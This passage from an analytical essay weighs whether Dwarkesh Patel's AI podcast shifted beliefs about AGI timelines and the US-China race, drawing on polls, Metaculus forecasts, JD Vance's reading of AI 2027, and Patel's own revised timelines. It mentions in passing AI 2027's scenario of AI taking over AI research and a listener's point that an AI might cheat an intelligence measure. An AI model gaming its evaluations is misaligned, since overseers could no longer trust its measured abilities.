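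Much of the public also worried about China without listening to Patel's guests. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, when 2,000 Americans were asked in the spring of 2025 how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 72% chose 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. People who knew more about AI were keener on American leadership, but no more or less worried about China's. If listening to AI podcasts made people fear China, we might expect those who knew the most about AI to worry more. This is only weak evidence about Patel's listeners, because RAND measured familiarity with things like ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and very few of the 2,000 can have been regular listeners.

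People can also believe in a race with China and still not want AI development to go faster. In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead. An episode could therefore strengthen someone's belief in the race without changing their view of regulation.

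### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future by Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years, while an American company tries to stay ahead of a Chinese one. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on the show in April 2025, on the day they published it. The interview ran more than two and a half hours. According to Patel's timestamps, about 25 minutes covered whether an intelligence explosion is likely and 12 covered the race with China.

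Vice President JD Vance is the most powerful person known to have read the paper. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it but hadn't listened to Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Nothing in his answer connects his reading to Patel.

Vance's remark is good evidence that an argument can get from Patel's guests to the top of the government, but only weak evidence that it got there through Patel's show. One of Vance's staff could have heard Patel's episode and printed out the paper, but could just as easily have heard Douthat's or seen the paper on X.

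It is also unclear how *AI 2027* affected Vance's beliefs. Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer clearly expresses the belief that the two countries are in a race, but he had criticized China for years before the paper came out.

### Forecasts after the Karpathy and Sutskever interviews

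Forecasting sites such as Metaculus offer another way to look for an effect. The site collects predictions from thousands of people on questions including when AGI will arrive, and records how the combined forecast changes. If Karpathy's statement that AGI was a decade away persuaded people, the forecast should have shifted to a later date after his interview came out on 17 October 2025. In his interview, released on 25 November, Sutskever put machines that learn like humans 5 to 20 years away, a range wide enough that it could have moved a forecaster in either direction.

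Comparing the forecasts before and after each interview remains to be done, and the effect would be hard to see even if it were real. When some forecasters change their dates and the rest don't, the median moves by roughly:

Change in median = share of forecasters who change × average change

If a tenth of forecasters heard Karpathy and each added three years to their forecast, the median would move by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 years, or less than four months. This assumes that their original forecasts were spread much like everyone else's. The median can also shift that much when a few new forecasters join.

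Other news would also make the interview's effect hard to isolate. Google released Gemini 3 a week before the Sutskever interview, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the day before it. These strong models could have made forecasters expect AGI sooner, while Sutskever's explanation of what current methods lacked could have made some of them expect it later. If the forecast had not changed that week, the two effects might have cancelled out, or neither might have existed.

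The Karpathy interview would make the cleaner test. A researcher could ask Metaculus forecasters whether they had heard it, then compare how listeners and non-listeners changed their forecasts. The listeners would still be self-selected, but the comparison would be far more informative than the overall median.

### Patel's own change of mind

The best-documented change of belief connected with the show is its host's own. Discussing the ideas in his book on Limitless Podcast, Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In May 2026 he told TRIGGERnometry he estimated that AI that can do anything humans can was five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036.

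Six months later he had changed his mind. In his 13 November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI might be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. Matching the best experts in every field is harder than doing whatever an ordinary person can do, so his timeline shortened by more than the difference between the dates.

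He credited debates "both on and off the podcast" and AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, especially mathematics. The shorter notes to the audio version, which moon.fm (2026) reproduces, mention only the debates, so quoting them without the essay would overstate the podcast's role.

In August, Patel introduced an interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by writing that he had "historically been skeptical" of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could rapidly build better AI. He thought a shortage of computing power and of data from human experts would hold it back.

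On 11 September Patel published a debate between John Schulman and two other researchers, in which the three spent more than 17 minutes on how much of AI's progress comes from better data. Six days later he released an interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI that included 18 minutes on what AI's success in mathematics implied for AI research. That subject became the first main argument of Patel's essay. He wrote that AI is best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has even more use for such answers than mathematics does.

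Patel also funded research on his own objection. He said he had spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing for a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that since 2019, better data had improved the first stage of training more than better model designs had. But the data had improved mainly because researchers had got better at filtering it and at generating artificial data. AI researchers can do that without help from doctors or lawyers, so an AI that could replace those researchers could probably do it too. This made his objection about expert data much weaker.

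This is unusually good evidence of a change of belief, because Patel stated both views in public and explained his reasons at the time, in dated interviews. It is still hard to say how much of the change the interviews caused, since other events could also have changed his mind. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, in the middle of the series. In early November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on three months it had spent inside Anthropic. It found that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

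Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. The *AI 2027* team shortened its timelines sharply, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were doing so in response to METR. He was a little impatient with them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. Even if Patel had never recorded a debate, he might have reached the same conclusion by Christmas from reading the METR report.

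Discussions off the podcast also make it harder to tell how much the show itself changed Patel's views. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay. Patel also drew on a conversation with his friend Sholto Douglas about how researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Larsen and Douglas already had strong views about how fast AI would improve. Patel seems to have moved towards the opinion of the people around him, which he heard both on and off the podcast.

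Patel's experience is also weak evidence about his listeners. He prepares for days or weeks, chooses the questions, and can keep asking until he is satisfied, while a listener hears the result once, perhaps while driving. If Patel needed three months of preparing and interviewing to change his mind, one episode is unlikely to change the minds of many listeners who shared his initial doubts.

The essay may be more persuasive than any single interview, because Patel had a reputation as a sceptic. A well-informed doubter who changes his mind and explains why gives listeners more reason to reconsider than someone who has always expected AGI next year. Mowshowitz gave Patel's change of mind its own section in his review of the month's new forecasts, alongside Christiano's and those of the *AI 2027* team, so at least one close follower of the field thought it was news.

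The listeners whose responses we have were not persuaded. Jim, a reader who uses AI every day in his job, wrote that Patel's account was "not what I am seeing at all". Cindy Wu argued on X that before an AI can improve its score on a measure of intelligence, somebody has to define a measure it can't cheat. She thought this was most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel had skipped it. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

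Patel chose which objections to reply to, so these aren't a representative sample. People who found the essay convincing had less reason to write in, and he had less reason to read their comments aloud. He could easily have polled the same listeners on their AI timelines before and after they heard the essay, and he could still do so for the next one.

### The case for influence and the case against

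There are three main arguments that the show changes beliefs. First, its audience includes an unusual number of people who build AI, so a small change in their beliefs could matter a lot. Second, these listeners hear arguments early, sometimes on the day a guest first publishes them. Third, the show gives them common phrases and reference points, so two engineers who have never met can argue about whether AGI is "a decade away" and both know whose claim they are discussing.

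There are also reasons to doubt that the show changed these beliefs. Many listeners may already agree with what they hear. The guests contradict one another, so the show doesn't consistently promote one view. AI has also improved so quickly that anyone following it had reason to shorten their timelines even without listening to the podcast.

Each of these arguments predicts something that a researcher could look for.

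| Argument | What it predicts | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| The audience is concentrated | Lab staff who listen change their views more than colleagues who don't | Nobody seems to have compared them |
| Listeners hear ideas early | They adopt new beliefs before people who rely on the press | Unchecked for timelines; the race belief was widespread years before Aschenbrenner's interview |
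| The show supplies a vocabulary | Its phrases turn up in insiders' arguments | Partly confirmed, but people can repeat a phrase they disagree with |
| Listeners already agree | Well-informed people change little | Supported by the Harvard event, and weakly by the experiment on AI experts |
| Guests disagree | Listeners' forecasts spread out, while the average barely moves | Unchecked |
| AI progress is the real cause | People who don't listen change their views at the same time, and by as much | Many forecasters changed together in November 2026, but nobody has separated listeners from the rest |

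The argument about vocabulary is the easiest to confirm but probably the least important. Reporters and commentators repeated Huang's phrases from his interview, and Karpathy's forecast seems to have come up in a conversation with David Sacks. But Washington policy circles got some of their most important terms, such as "short timelines" and "fast takeoffs", from AI safety debates that predate the show.

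AI progress is the strongest rival explanation for what happened in 2026. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) described employees across OpenAI and Anthropic rapidly revising their expectations in September. He attributed this to the experience of working alongside thousands of AI agents, in companies where people were already anxious about AI. Employees who watch agents do their work all day can see them improving without hearing about it in an interview. Lambert also thought that the culture of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any worry about AI, and a popular podcast could contribute to this.

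The timing here also counts against the show's influence. In his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Noah Smith wrote on 27 September that belief in a "fast takeoff" was already widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Patel's essay came out almost seven weeks later. He can't have caused a belief that his listeners in the industry held before he did, though his debates in August and September may have contributed to it.

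AI progress is a less complete explanation for changes in belief in earlier years. In June 2024, people could look at the same models and disagree completely about where they were heading, so a persuasive account of the trend could make more of a difference. If the show ever changed many insiders' timelines, the interviews from spring 2024 are the most likely to have done so. Their effect is also the hardest to study now, because after two years of rapid progress people can't reliably remember what they believed before.

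Guests who disagree can change listeners' beliefs without changing the average. In their debate in November 2026, Kokotajlo told Patel that he expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. If 100 listeners all started with a date of 2033, and Kokotajlo persuaded half of them to move three years earlier while Erdil persuaded the other half to move three years later, the average would still be 2033. A researcher who compared only averages would wrongly conclude that the episode had no effect.
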